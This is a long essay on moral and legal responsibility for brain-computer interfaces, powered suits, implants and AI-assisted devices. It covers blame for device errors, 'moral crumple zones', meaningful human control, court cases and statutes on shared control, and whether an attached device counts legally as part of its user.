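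Rainey and colleagues discuss a similar case. Bob controls a robotic arm by vividly imagining its movements, and during an argument it punches Alex. Bob says he didn't mean to. If he had used an ordinary arm, hardly anyone would believe him, because people have so much control over their arms. With the robotic arm, his excuse might be true. He may have imagined the punch involuntarily, or the device may have mistaken other brain activity for a command.

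Someone with ordinary arms can vividly imagine throwing a glass and easily refrain, because imagining it doesn't move her muscles. Turning a plan into an action takes a further step, which the device may skip. Rainey and colleagues call this step the "I" factor and say that nobody knows what it consists of in the brain. Engineers therefore can't simply program a decoder to wait for it, which limits even a highly skilled user's control.

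Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, describes the difficulty as an extra link in a chain:

X ⇒ M ⇒ Y

X is the user's intention, M is the movement she imagines to carry it out, and Y is what the device does. Without a BCI, the intention leads directly to bodily movement. With one, the user may imagine several movements at once, and the device may act on one she was only contemplating. Mehta argues that the result can be voluntary, because she was deliberately operating the device, but also unintentional, because it did not match her intention. That description fits a woman who was moving a drum when the arm struck her colleague, but it fits less well if she was resting and did not intend to use the arm.

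If the image came to her involuntarily, she seems no more to blame than anyone else who has had an ugly thought. Miller reaches the same verdict in *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* about a man whose prosthetic arm throws water in a colleague's face when he involuntarily imagines it. Miller reasons that the man isn't to blame for the throw because he isn't to blame for the image that caused it.

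Miller finds cases involving plans much harder to judge. Terry, who has ordinary arms, is standing on a skyscraper with a business rival. He decides to push the rival off at some point in the future, but moments later his conscience troubles him and he abandons the plan. Barry makes the same plan and would also have abandoned it, but his implant registers it as a command to act now, and his prosthetic arms push the rival to his death. Barry seems more blameworthy than Terry, since he knew in general that implants can make this error. Yet the only difference between them is a malfunction that neither controlled. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether it can affect how much blame someone deserves.

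One possible answer is that Barry could have avoided the death by never forming such plans. This would hold people with implants to a stricter standard than everyone else, who can be furious for a minute and calm down without hurting anyone. A person who depends on an implant needs to be able to do that just as much. It seems fairer to ask whether Barry used the device carelessly. Miller compares him to Jerry, whose car sometimes veers to the right. Jerry can't afford to repair it and has no other way to get to work, and one evening it veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment. If so, it is because he chose to drive a car he knew was dangerous, whatever he was thinking about when it veered.

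The same approach works for the arm in the waste store. Suppose the woman has 20 angry images a day while somebody is within its reach, and the implant mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a command. The expected number of blows in a working year of 250 days is

20 × 250 × 1/10,000 = 0.5.

She might work for two years before the arm hit anyone, and the chance on any given day would be about 0.2 per cent, so the first blow could reasonably surprise her. But if the manufacturer has sold 1,000 of these implants to people like her, it should expect about 500 blows a year. Knowing that, it should provide a slower arm or a guard around it, and if it does neither, it has no excuse when an arm breaks someone's nose. Matthias denies that such statistics settle who is responsible, because they can't predict a particular error, but the manufacturer doesn't need to predict one to know that it should take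 precautions.

A user's responsibility also depends on why she has the device. Rainey and colleagues compare Nina, who needs a BCI-controlled wheelchair for everyday life, with Rick, who uses one for fun. If both accidentally hit a bystander, Rainey and colleagues would blame Rick more, because he had no need to take the risk. For Nina they propose something like the "reasonable adjustment" that British employers must make for disabled staff, though she would still be to blame if she ignored the chance of hitting someone.

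An augmented operator fits neither description. The woman in case 3 may be able to move drums by hand, so she doesn't need the implant the way Nina needs her wheelchair, but she isn't using it for fun either. If her employer made the implant a condition of the job, the employer chose the risk, and the stricter standard for Rick should apply mainly to the employer. Rainey and colleagues' distinction works best when the person who uses the device also decided to use it.

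### When a program chooses the words

Speech implants raise the same questions more sharply, because people care about the exact words they use. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) describes a device whose user imagines saying something. Electrodes record activity in the part of her brain that would move her mouth, and a decoder turns it into sound. A statistical language model calculates which syllables and words are likely to come next. This makes the device faster and more reliable, but some of what it voices may come from the model and not from her.

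A program that fills gaps with likely words can do damage in the waste store. Suppose the woman tries to say "Don't open the blue drum," but the signal for the first word is weak. If requests to open drums are far more common in the hall than requests not to, the program may leave out "Don't." The sentence would then be the opposite of what she meant, even if every component worked as its designers intended. Maslen and Rainey distinguish technical accuracy, where each stage correctly represents the one before, from semantic accuracy, where the output matches what the user wanted to say.

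Semantic accuracy can be hard even to define. People often start a sentence with only what Maslen and Rainey call a hazy intention, such as to disagree with someone, and find the words as they go. If the implant produces a polite objection when she might have been blunt, she may have had no earlier sentence in mind to compare it with. Maslen and Rainey therefore think that control over the process matters more for speech than for movement. The woman doesn't mind which way the arm's elbow bends as long as the drum reaches the trolley, but she may mind a great deal whether she called her colleague "careful" or "slow".

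They also separate responsibility for an utterance from ownership of it. A user owns what the device says if she endorses its content as representing her, whatever part she played in causing it. A user who leaves the predictive setting on to save time, knowing that it is sometimes rude, may be responsible for an insult she doesn't endorse. Another may happily adopt a joke the model made up, although she can take little credit for it.

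A device may also voice something the user never meant to say. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, imagines someone with a speech implant listening to a long conference talk. In one version, the thought "when will this end?" occurs to him unprompted. In another, he thinks it deliberately, out of frustration. The implant says it aloud in both. He is responsible for the deliberate thought, but Rainey considers it unfair to hold him responsible for the speech in either version, since he did not intend to voice it. Rainey argues that to be responsible for the speech, a user must be able to guide what the device says and to regulate it, which includes being able to stop it from saying something.

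One way to give users this power is to let them hear or read each sentence before anyone else does. Bradford Smith could do this with the replies that Grok drafted for him, so it is reasonable to take him at his word when he accepts responsibility for them. The man whose software infers when he is trying to speak has less protection, unless he can stop a sentence in time. Rainey and colleagues expect that a preview would make speech slower than normal conversation. They doubt that anything similar would suit a robotic arm, whose user may need to act quickly and already finds the work tiring. A preview would have prevented the injury to the colleague's nose in the waste store, but it might also stop the woman from catching a falling drum.

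### The nearest human

When people can't easily tell who caused an accident, they may blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

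One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, but a control panel light had led them to think that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly in conditions that the automation normally handled. The operators did make mistakes in both accidents, so Elish's point is about how much of the blame they received.

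*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) describes a similar case, the death of maintenance worker Kenji Urada in 1981. He was working on a hydraulic robot arm that was still powered on, and it knocked him into another machine, which crushed him. Urada was blamed for breaking the safety protocol.

The woman in the waste store could become a moral crumple zone in several ways. If the powered suit in case 2 averages her steering with its own and walks into a pillar, a video will show her hitting the pillar but not the suit's part in the steering. The implant's log in case 3 begins with a signal from her brain, so the rest of the movement can look like her doing. In case 4 the firm might try to keep her in control by requiring her approval before the machines change their routes. If each of the forty machines needs approval once every five minutes, she will receive a request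 every seven and a half seconds. She can't check them properly, but if a machine breaks someone's leg, the record will show that she approved its route.

A person "in the loop" therefore does not guarantee safety, as Walker-Munro and Assaad also argue. They imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy because sensor drones have identified it as a military target, when it is actually carrying refugees. The pilot made the final decision, but if she had no way of checking what the drones reported, her approval added very little protection.

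The experiments on the sense of agency suggest that an operator may even blame herself for an accident she couldn't have prevented, because a good copilot may make her feel in control of movements she hardly influenced. Investigators should treat her confession as evidence of how the movement felt to her and test separately what she could have changed.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people thought that a human should do more than press a button. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires someone involved in designing or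 operating the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to steer, so a well-designed driverless train could satisfy both. Having a person approve each request isn't enough either, since the woman approving 480 an hour could satisfy neither condition.

In case 2, tracking can fail because the suit's model of what she wants is too simple. Suppose she twists her back sharply to keep a drum away from a colleague who has stepped in front of her. The suit corrects the twist to protect her spine and swings the drum into him. It responded to her safety but not to his, which mattered more at that moment. Tracing is easier, provided the engineer who set the suit's share of the steering understood that the suit could override a wearer in an emergency.

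The program in case 3 that always fetches the more likely drum fails the tracking condition on days when the woman wants the unusual one. It could still satisfy the tracing condition if she knew this and had accepted it in exchange for fewer errors. Nobody could blame the program for sending the wrong drum, but they could ask her why she had accepted a setting that ignored her exceptions. If the supplier changed the program overnight without telling her, the person who understood it would be at the supplier, and responsibility should move there.

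In case 4 the machines go round the blocked aisle. If fallen boxes are blocking it, everyone would want this. But someone may have taped off the aisle because a colleague is repairing the floor nearby, and a machine that treats the tape as just another obstacle does not take the repair into account. Tracing can also fail when knowledge of the system is scattered. The designer understands the route planner but has never seen the hall, while the woman knows the hall but not how the planner works, so neither knows enough to foresee the accident. The firm could fix this by training her or by bringing the designer to the hall.

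The Oxford Uehiro Centre has published a similar example, in which a man sends a neuro-controlled robot to buy groceries and it mows down 40 people at the deli counter. He neither intended the harm nor physically carried it out, so the usual legal elements of a crime seem to be missing. The robot failed the tracking condition because it responded to the goal he gave it but not to his other reasons, which included not hurting anyone. He took those reasons for granted and did not make sure the robot could respond to them.

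These conditions are more useful for designing a system than for judging an accident. They don't specify how many reasons a machine must respond to, and it can't respond to all of them when people want different things. The firm wants the hall empty by Friday, while the man repairing the floor wants the machines to stay away. Somebody has to decide whose reasons the machines should follow, and that person should be among those who answer for the result.

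### How courts and legislatures divide responsibility

Cars have given courts the most practice with shared control. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

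0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment. Tesla said that it would appeal.

Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame, noting that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. This would have been a strong argument if responsibility followed the machine's share of control, as in the blending rule for the powered suit. But the plaintiffs also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and for giving them too much confidence in it. A maker can be responsible for how its product leads people to behave, including when they override it. McGee had also taken his eyes off the road, so he was not simply a moral crumple zone.

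The percentages look more exact than they are. They have to add up to 100 because they divide a sum of money, but blame has no fixed total to divide. If two people push a man off a roof together, each may deserve as much blame as if she had done it alone.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility by time instead. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The person in the driving seat is then a "user-in-charge". While an authorised self-driving feature is on, she is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, and a government-authorised company answers for it. If the vehicle signals her to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which she is responsible again. She remains responsible throughout for matters such as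 insurance. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

This should make it harder to use people in cars as moral crumple zones, because a driver can't lose her immunity just by being present. But the method only works if there is a clear moment when control passes between person and machine. The forty machines in case 4 could have one, and so could a robotic arm that moves by itself once the woman has chosen a drum. The suit in case 2 has none, because she and the program steer together all day. A jury that assigns percentages can deal with the suit more easily, but only after someone has been hurt.

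California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the excuse that Bryson feared. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The statute covers people who use AI as well as developers, so it could also apply to the woman with the implant. If her arm broke a colleague's nose in California and he sued her, she could not defend herself just by saying that the program acted on its own. But she could say that she had no warning of the fault, while the 500 blows a year had given the manufacturer plenty of warning.

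### Sharing responsibility without finding where the human ends

Walker-Munro and Assaad think identifying where a human ends and a machine begins could become a significant challenge for the law. Courts and legislatures have so far managed without doing it. The jury in Miami had to decide what McGee and Tesla should each have done, not whether McGee and his car were one agent or how much of the driving was human. The British statute draws a line between two periods of time, which would be equally useful if the driver had a pacemaker or a mechanical hand.

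They do need the legal line between persons and things, since somebody has to be able to pay, explain or go to prison. That line is clear in cases 1 to 4, where the woman, her employer and the manufacturers are persons and the machines are things. The difficult questions in these cases are about what each person controlled, knew and had a duty to prevent.

Case 5 looks like an exception because the device is so closely involved in the operator's thinking. But when it gives her a false memory of where a drum stands, the manufacturer can be right that she misremembered, and she can be right that the product was faulty. If an artificial heart valve fails and its owner faints at the wheel, a court can find that the driver did nothing wrong and that the manufacturer should pay, without first deciding whether the valve was part of him.

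The case is harder if the device affects her judgement. It might make her slightly less cautious, so that she remembers a drum is leaking but sends a colleague to it without a mask because fetching one doesn't seem worth the trouble. She has control and knowledge, and she acts for a reason. To tell whether she deserves the blame, we seem to need to know whether the carelessness is hers or the machine's.

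Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can make patients gamble compulsively, and some of those patients have already won compensation from manufacturers. Their cases depended on whether the drug had changed their behaviour and whether anyone had warned them, and nobody had to decide whether the drug had become part of them. The same questions could be asked about the woman in case 5. If she knew that the device made her careless and kept the setting because she enjoyed the confidence, much of the blame is hers. If the supplier changed the setting overnight, she has a good excuse, and she would have the same excuse if the supplier had changed living tissue in her brain.

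## Whether an attached machine is part of the person

A court can decide who should pay for a faulty memory device without deciding whether the device is part of the woman who carries it. That question is harder to avoid when someone breaks a device. Suppose the woman in the waste store has a prosthetic arm, and a colleague loses his temper and stamps on it. He has attacked her if the arm is part of her, but if it is one of her possessions, he has damaged her property, as he would by stamping on her laptop.

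### Persons and things in law

*Everyday Cyborgs* (Quigley and Ayihongbe, 2018) examines how British law handles people with artificial parts, from hip replacements to insulin pumps and bionic eyes. It explains that the law has one set of rules for persons, covering wrongs such as assault, and another for things, covering matters such as theft and sale. A device is legally a thing when a hospital buys it, but its status is much less clear once a surgeon has implanted it.

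The House of Lords decided a related question in 2005, in the case of a robber named Bentham. He had pushed his fingers against the inside of his jacket to make it look as if he had a gun, and prosecutors charged him with possessing an imitation firearm. The judges ruled that he had not possessed one, because people can possess only what is separate from themselves, and his fingers were part of him.

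In 1983 the British health department had taken a different approach to implants, announcing that an implant becomes the patient's property when a surgeon puts it in, remains so if it is removed, and normally passes to the patient's heirs. By the reasoning in Bentham's case, a pacemaker can't be both a patient's property and part of her. Quigley and Ayihongbe doubt that the notice has any firm basis in law, and no court had tested it when they wrote.

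### Damage and compensation

Whether the machine counts as part of the person or as property affects how severely a court can punish the colleague. It makes little difference for the least serious offences. Under the English sentencing guidelines that Quigley and Ayihongbe cite, minor criminal damage and the mildest common assault had the same maximum penalty, a fine. Significant damage to property carried a maximum of 12 weeks in custody, while the second-lowest category of assault causing actual bodily harm carried up to 51 weeks.

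Compensation differs too. The owner of a broken object can usually claim the cost of repair or replacement and some resulting losses, such as the cost of hiring a substitute. An injured person can also claim for pain and for the things she can no longer do. In 2018 the tariff for these ran from £1,950 for certain orthopaedic injuries to £322,060 for very severe brain damage. If the woman can't pick up her child during the six months she waits for a new arm, the price of the arm doesn't compensate her for that.

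The contrast is even sharper in air travel, where the treaty on international flights treats a wheelchair in the hold as baggage. If the airline wrecks it, the treaty normally limits compensation to about 1,500 special drawing rights (roughly US$2,000), unless the passenger declared a higher value beforehand. A powered chair can cost ten times as much. If the airline injures the passenger's body, the corresponding limit is a hundred times higher, and it does not apply if the airline was at fault.

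Courts can protect people through their belongings without treating the belongings as body parts. In 1967 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled for Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician. He had been queuing for a buffet lunch when a manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club would not serve him. The court held that this was battery, the civil wrong of harmful or offensive contact, although the manager had not touched Fisher's body. The court was protecting Fisher's dignity, and the plate mattered because he was holding it.

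Quigley and Ayihongbe report a similar proposal for prostheses from Imogen Goold and colleagues. The ordinary law of theft and criminal damage would apply to an unattached prosthesis, but someone who damaged one while a person was wearing it could be guilty of an offence against that person. Common assault doesn't require bodily injury, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that damage to the arm counts as one. This would cover the colleague in the waste store, but the charge might be only the mildest form of assault. If the woman can't use her arm for six months, the court would still have to decide whether that counts as a serious injury.

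### Damage to a device as assault

Carter and Palermos (2016), in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, extend this reasoning to devices that people merely carry. They argue that if the extended mind thesis is right and a laptop or phone can be part of its owner's mind, then intentionally damaging it can be a personal assault, provided she had integrated it into her thinking in the right way. Chalmers accepts a similar consequence, writing that if the thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft (quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*).

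Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a philosophy podcast, raised three difficulties for this argument: the owner feels no pain when someone breaks the phone, losing it may not disable her, and she can buy another. In a 2006 English case, a man had cut off his former partner's ponytail without her consent. The High Court held that this could be actual bodily harm, even though cutting hair doesn't hurt or disable anyone and hair grows back. The case suggests that lawyers should not give too much weight to any of the three difficulties.

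But the ponytail case doesn't help to show that a phone is part of its owner. The judges didn't need to ask whether the ponytail was part of the woman, because it was growing from her head. Whether a phone is part of its owner is disputed, and Carter and Palermos rely on the extended mind thesis to settle it. Someone who rejects that thesis, as Rupert does, can still agree that smashing a phone is sometimes much worse than its price suggests.

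Ruiz Rivera, in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, considers whether the extended mind gains support from fitting our legal and ethical judgments better than its rivals do. This support would be weak. The theory has a judgment to fit only if people already think that breaking Otto's notebook is like injuring him, and in that case the law could respond to the judgment directly, with a heavier penalty for destroying something a person needs in order to remember.

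The proposal also fits awkwardly with the fact that people can sell their phones but not their fingers. Carter and Palermos could say that a phone stops being part of its owner when she hands it over, as a ponytail does when she sells it to a wigmaker. That seems acceptable, but the owner could then end the phone's special status whenever she likes, which makes the phone unlike most of her body.

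### Four possible tests

Quigley and Ayihongbe argue that the division between person and thing breaks down by degrees, as a device becomes more closely integrated with the body, supports or replaces more of its functions, and makes the person more dependent on it. They don't offer a precise test for when a device becomes part of someone, but they think the division disappears altogether for devices that keep people alive, such as some pacemakers. Other tests depend on whether the user feels that the device belongs to her body, or whether she could easily replace it. These tests give different results for five common devices.

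| Device | Attachment | Dependence | Felt as part of oneself | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair | While the user sits in it | High, for getting about | Often | Hard if someone fitted it to her body |
| Prosthetic arm | Until she takes it off | Varies with the task | Varies between users | Takes time to fit |
| Pacemaker | Inside the body | Sometimes total | Many patients rarely notice it | Requires surgery |
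| Neural implant | Inside the skull | Depends on its function | Varies widely | Requires surgery, if anyone still makes it |
| Phone | None | High for memory and contact | Sometimes | Easy, except for contents with no copy |

Attachment is a poor test of whether a machine is part of a person, although a police officer can see it. A court-ordered electronic ankle tag is attached to the offender, but nobody thinks that cutting it off injures her. A wheelchair user who has moved to a sofa is no longer attached to her chair, yet someone who wheels it away leaves her unable to cross the room.

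Dependence better explains why some interference is so serious. A person who deliberately unplugs a patient's ventilator may be guilty of murder, even though the ventilator belongs to the hospital and will be used for another patient next week. Quigley and Ayihongbe would probably point out that a ventilator is much less integrated with the body than a pacemaker. That is true, but then keeping someone alive can't by itself make a machine part of her. It is also hard to say how much integration would be enough. An external pacemaker, for example, has its box outside the body but wires running to the heart.

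A user's own feeling about whether a machine is part of them is an unreliable test, because it can be wrong in both directions. After a stroke, some patients insist that their paralysed arm belongs to somebody else, but cutting the arm would still injure them. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a fake hand in time with the participant's own hidden hand, and within minutes many participants feel that the fake hand is theirs. Hitting it with a hammer would frighten them but not injure them.

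How easily a part can be replaced matters mainly for how much harm someone does by breaking it. If the woman keeps an identical arm in her locker, the colleague has deprived her of an arm for ten minutes instead of six months. But having a spare doesn't determine whether he broke part of her or something she owned, just as a kidney would not become a possession if surgeons could grow a new one overnight.

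The pacemaker does well on most of the tests and the phone does poorly on attachment, but the wheelchair and the prosthetic arm get mixed results. A legislature could combine the tests into a score, but it would have to know the score's purpose, because setting a penalty requires knowing how badly losing the device affected the user, while writing airport security rules requires knowing whether she can take it off.

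### Repossession, switching off and updates

If the woman stops paying the instalments on her arm, the supplier might expect to take it back, as it could a car. But if the arm is legally part of her, the supplier has lost it for good, and companies might refuse to sell such arms on credit. Lawmakers have found a compromise for other equipment. US federal bankruptcy law, for example, lists professionally prescribed health aids among the property that people can keep. This protects a hearing aid from most creditors without classifying it as part of the body.

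An implant has further protection because repossessing it requires surgery, and operating on someone without her consent is battery, even to recover company property. But Quigley and Ayihongbe describe how manufacturers of ordinary electronic devices sometimes "brick" them, or disable them remotely, when a customer breaks the software licence. Buying the hardware doesn't normally transfer the rights in its software, so a company that could never lawfully cut out a neural implant might claim that its licence lets it switch the implant off, with much the same effect on the patient.

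It would be safer to treat remote deactivation as an interference with the patient's body, whoever owns the software. Quigley and Ayihongbe similarly think that hacking the device is to some extent hacking the person. They note that British computer-misuse law focuses on computers and that its penalties are lighter than those for seriously harming people. If the patient died, prosecutors could also bring charges such as manslaughter or murder, but they would have to prove that the hacking caused the death.

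Treating a device as part of the patient can also work against her. Doctors in many countries may switch off a pacemaker at a competent patient's request, because she has the right to refuse treatment. If the pacemaker counted as one of her organs, switching it off could look more like stopping her heart than ending treatment. Someone who wants control over how she dies may prefer the law to regard the device as a machine.

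Updates raise a related problem. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new software to close a security hole in about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Experience with earlier updates suggested a 0.003 per cent chance that a device would stop working completely:

465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14.

So about 14 devices might fail if everyone had the update. Patients had to visit a clinic for it, so they could discuss the risk with a doctor. The AI program in case 3 could receive its updates overnight, without anybody asking the woman. If a new version would change how she moves or remembers, she should be able to refuse it for the same reason she can refuse a new drug, even if the update would probably help her.

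### Searching a phone or a pacemaker

American police can normally search people they arrest, including their pockets, without a warrant. In 2009 officers in San Diego stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, arrested him, and found photographs and videos on his phone that linked him to a gang shooting. The government compared the phone to a cigarette packet, which officers could open if they found one in a suspect's pocket.

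In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the data on an arrested person's phone. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might mistake phones for an important feature of human anatomy, but the decision didn't depend on a phone being part of the body. Roberts reasoned that data can't injure an officer, and that a phone may hold years of messages, photographs and locations, far more than anyone could carry in physical form. Police can still inspect the phone's casing for a hidden razor blade, and can search its data without a warrant in some emergencies.

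Calling the phone part of Riley might have weakened his case, since the police were relying on their power to search his person. The inside of the body has stronger protection. In 1985 the Supreme Court refused to let Virginia prosecutors force a suspect to have surgery under general anaesthetic to recover a bullet. A court that called a neural implant "part of the person" would therefore have to decide whether searching it was more like searching a pocket or the inside of the body.

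Police can read many implants without surgery. After a fire at his Ohio house in 2016, Ross Compton told investigators that he had packed his belongings and thrown them out of a window. They got a warrant for his pacemaker data, and a cardiologist doubted that a man in his condition could have done this. A judge allowed prosecutors to use the data, but Compton died before his trial. The warrant met the standard that Riley set for phones. That standard may not be enough for an implant that records what someone is trying to say, because the implant is in effect part of the person's brain and they can't easily leave it at home as they could a phone.

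Patients may have trouble seeing the same data. Quigley and Ayihongbe describe an American with an implanted defibrillator, a device that can shock the heart back into rhythm. It sent data to its manufacturer, Medtronic, which passed reports to his doctor but refused to give him direct access. Medtronic said that US rules allowed it to report to doctors but not to patients. Data about a battery that keeps someone's heart going concern that person as well as the device.

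### When the maker fails

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had seizures that came without warning. She joined a trial in Melbourne of an implant made by the American company NeuroVista. Electrodes on her brain recorded its activity, and a handheld unit showed her how likely a seizure was, so that she could take medication or avoid danger. She began to do things she had not dared to do before and came to feel that she and the device were one.

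NeuroVista then ran out of money and advised the participants to have their implants removed. Leggett resisted. She and her husband tried to buy her device and were ready to remortgage their house, but they could not reach an agreement, and she was the last participant to give up the implant. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with her over six years. It argues that the removal "robbed" her of abilities to act that she had gained through the implant and may have infringed her rights as a patient. She described lasting grief and said that she had never felt as safe again.

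This account of one patient can't show how often people become so attached to an implant. Mark Cook had led the trial, so he was not a detached observer, although this may make his criticism of the outcome more credible. There is strong evidence that Leggett suffered a serious loss, but it is less clear that she lost part of herself. A person can be devastated and lose much of her independence when her guide dog dies, even though the dog was a separate animal.

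If the implant was legally part of her, she had a strong claim to refuse the operation, but every patient already has that right. Refusing would have left her with a device that nobody maintained, that could cause an infection, and whose battery would eventually fail. Classifying the device as part of her would not have obliged anyone to maintain it, just as people aren't entitled to a new kidney because the failed one was part of their body.

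Users of a retinal implant called Argus II had the opposite experience, because nobody took their implants away. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor on the user's belt, which passed signals to 60 electrodes inside the eye. Users saw flashes and rough shapes, which helped some of them find a doorway or follow a painted line. More than 350 people worldwide received implants from the American maker, Second Sight, for roughly $150,000 each, not including surgery and training.

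Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users were struggling to get repairs and technical help. Some still had electrodes in their eye even though their system had stopped working. One user needed an MRI, which can be dangerous for people with certain implants, and his doctors could not get the advice they wanted from the company.

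These users needed spare parts, technical documents and someone who could answer a doctor's questions, none of which an assault law would have provided. A regulator could require companies to set money aside for this before they implant anything, and to deposit their designs and software with a third party who could release them if the company failed. This would make trials more expensive and might prevent some from taking place. Still, because patients can't simply return the device, it seems reasonable for the company and its investors to bear more of that cost than the patients.

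In November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which calls for safeguards to protect the human mind and its freedom. UNESCO recommendations don't bind member states, so Leggett could not have used this one to compel a bankrupt company to keep her implant running. Patients in her position will still depend on national laws and on the contracts that companies sign before a trial.

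### Whether an enhanced soldier is a weapon

Armies also have to classify people who have devices attached to them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. *Soldier 2.0* (2016), by the international law specialists Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner, considers how the laws of war apply to enhanced soldiers. Suppose a soldier aims a drone through a neural implant, which fires the drone's weapon when it detects that she has recognised a target. It may seem odd for an Article 36 review to cover the drone but leave out the implant and the brain it reads.

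Lawyers can review the soldier and the implant together without calling the soldier a weapon, because "method of warfare" covers how people use their equipment. They can ask how often the implant mistakes surprise for recognition and whether the soldier can stop a shot in time. If the error rate is too high, they can prohibit the army from using the implant in that way, though it would make no sense to prohibit the soldier.

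Her legal position would be much worse if she were a weapon. An enemy may destroy a weapon wherever it finds one, or keep it, but may not attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Under the Third Geneva Convention, captors can take a prisoner's arms, but they must leave her personal belongings and not mutilate her. If part of a weapon is inside her skull, they can disconnect it from the drone, but their right to confiscate arms doesn't by itself allow them to cut it out. The implant can count as part of a weapon for the review and as part of a prisoner's body after capture.

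### State laws against personhood for AI

Some American states have passed laws to ensure that AI never becomes a legal person. It is unclear from their wording whether they could also affect a person with AI parts.

Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", with an exception for corporations and other bodies that the state already recognised. Utah followed in 2024. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, counts only these two as true nonpersonhood statutes. North Dakota's legislature considered a ban in 2023 but replaced it with a general definition of "person", so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) is slightly misleading when it lists North Dakota alongside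 them.

The same article reported in June 2026 that bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, is challenging Utah's law in a lawsuit filed in January 2025. Davis, writing for the organisation, says the lawsuit accuses the legislature of trying to dictate legal conclusions to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026.

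Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence or inanimate objects. It defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens and doesn't define artificial intelligence. The woman in case 5 still belongs to that species, so the statute doesn't affect her rights. A colleague who broke her memory device might argue that a court can't treat this as an assault without recognising personhood in an object. The court could reply that the right not to be attacked belongs to her and that the device has no rights.

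The definition would matter much more if surgeons replaced all her living tissue. On Olson's account, what remained would not be an organism, so it could hardly be a Homo sapiens, and a Utah judge might have to treat her as an object even though she had held rights all her life. The judge would probably look for a way to avoid this, but the statute doesn't provide one.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, poses a more immediate problem because it excludes AI systems from its definition of a person. It defines AI as any "software, machine, or system" that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computational methods. Someone might argue that the woman and her device together form such a system. The argument should fail, because the bill also counts every natural person as a person and nothing suggests that its sponsor wanted to exclude people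 with implants. According to News From The States, the sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to say that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

Two other provisions could affect her even if everyone agrees that she is a person. One makes the owner or user who employed an AI system responsible for harm it causes, although developers may also be liable for defects. If her memory device misled her about a drum, a court could treat her as the user of a tool, even if she could not tell its output from her own memories. The other provision attributes assets that an AI system generates to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". If she invented a better drum rack with the help of her device, its supplier might claim the invention as the developer, and she might claim it as the operator. Ohio's legislators could prevent both disputes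 with a clause on devices that form part of a person's thinking or bodily functions.

### One line or several rules

Lawmakers need a line between persons and things even if, as Dewey argued, they can decide what "person" means. But the law can recognize a woman with a prosthetic arm as a person without classifying the arm as part of her, or as a thing, for every purpose. A court can award her damages for personal injury when someone breaks the arm, let her sell it when she buys a better one, and require a warrant before the police read its memory.

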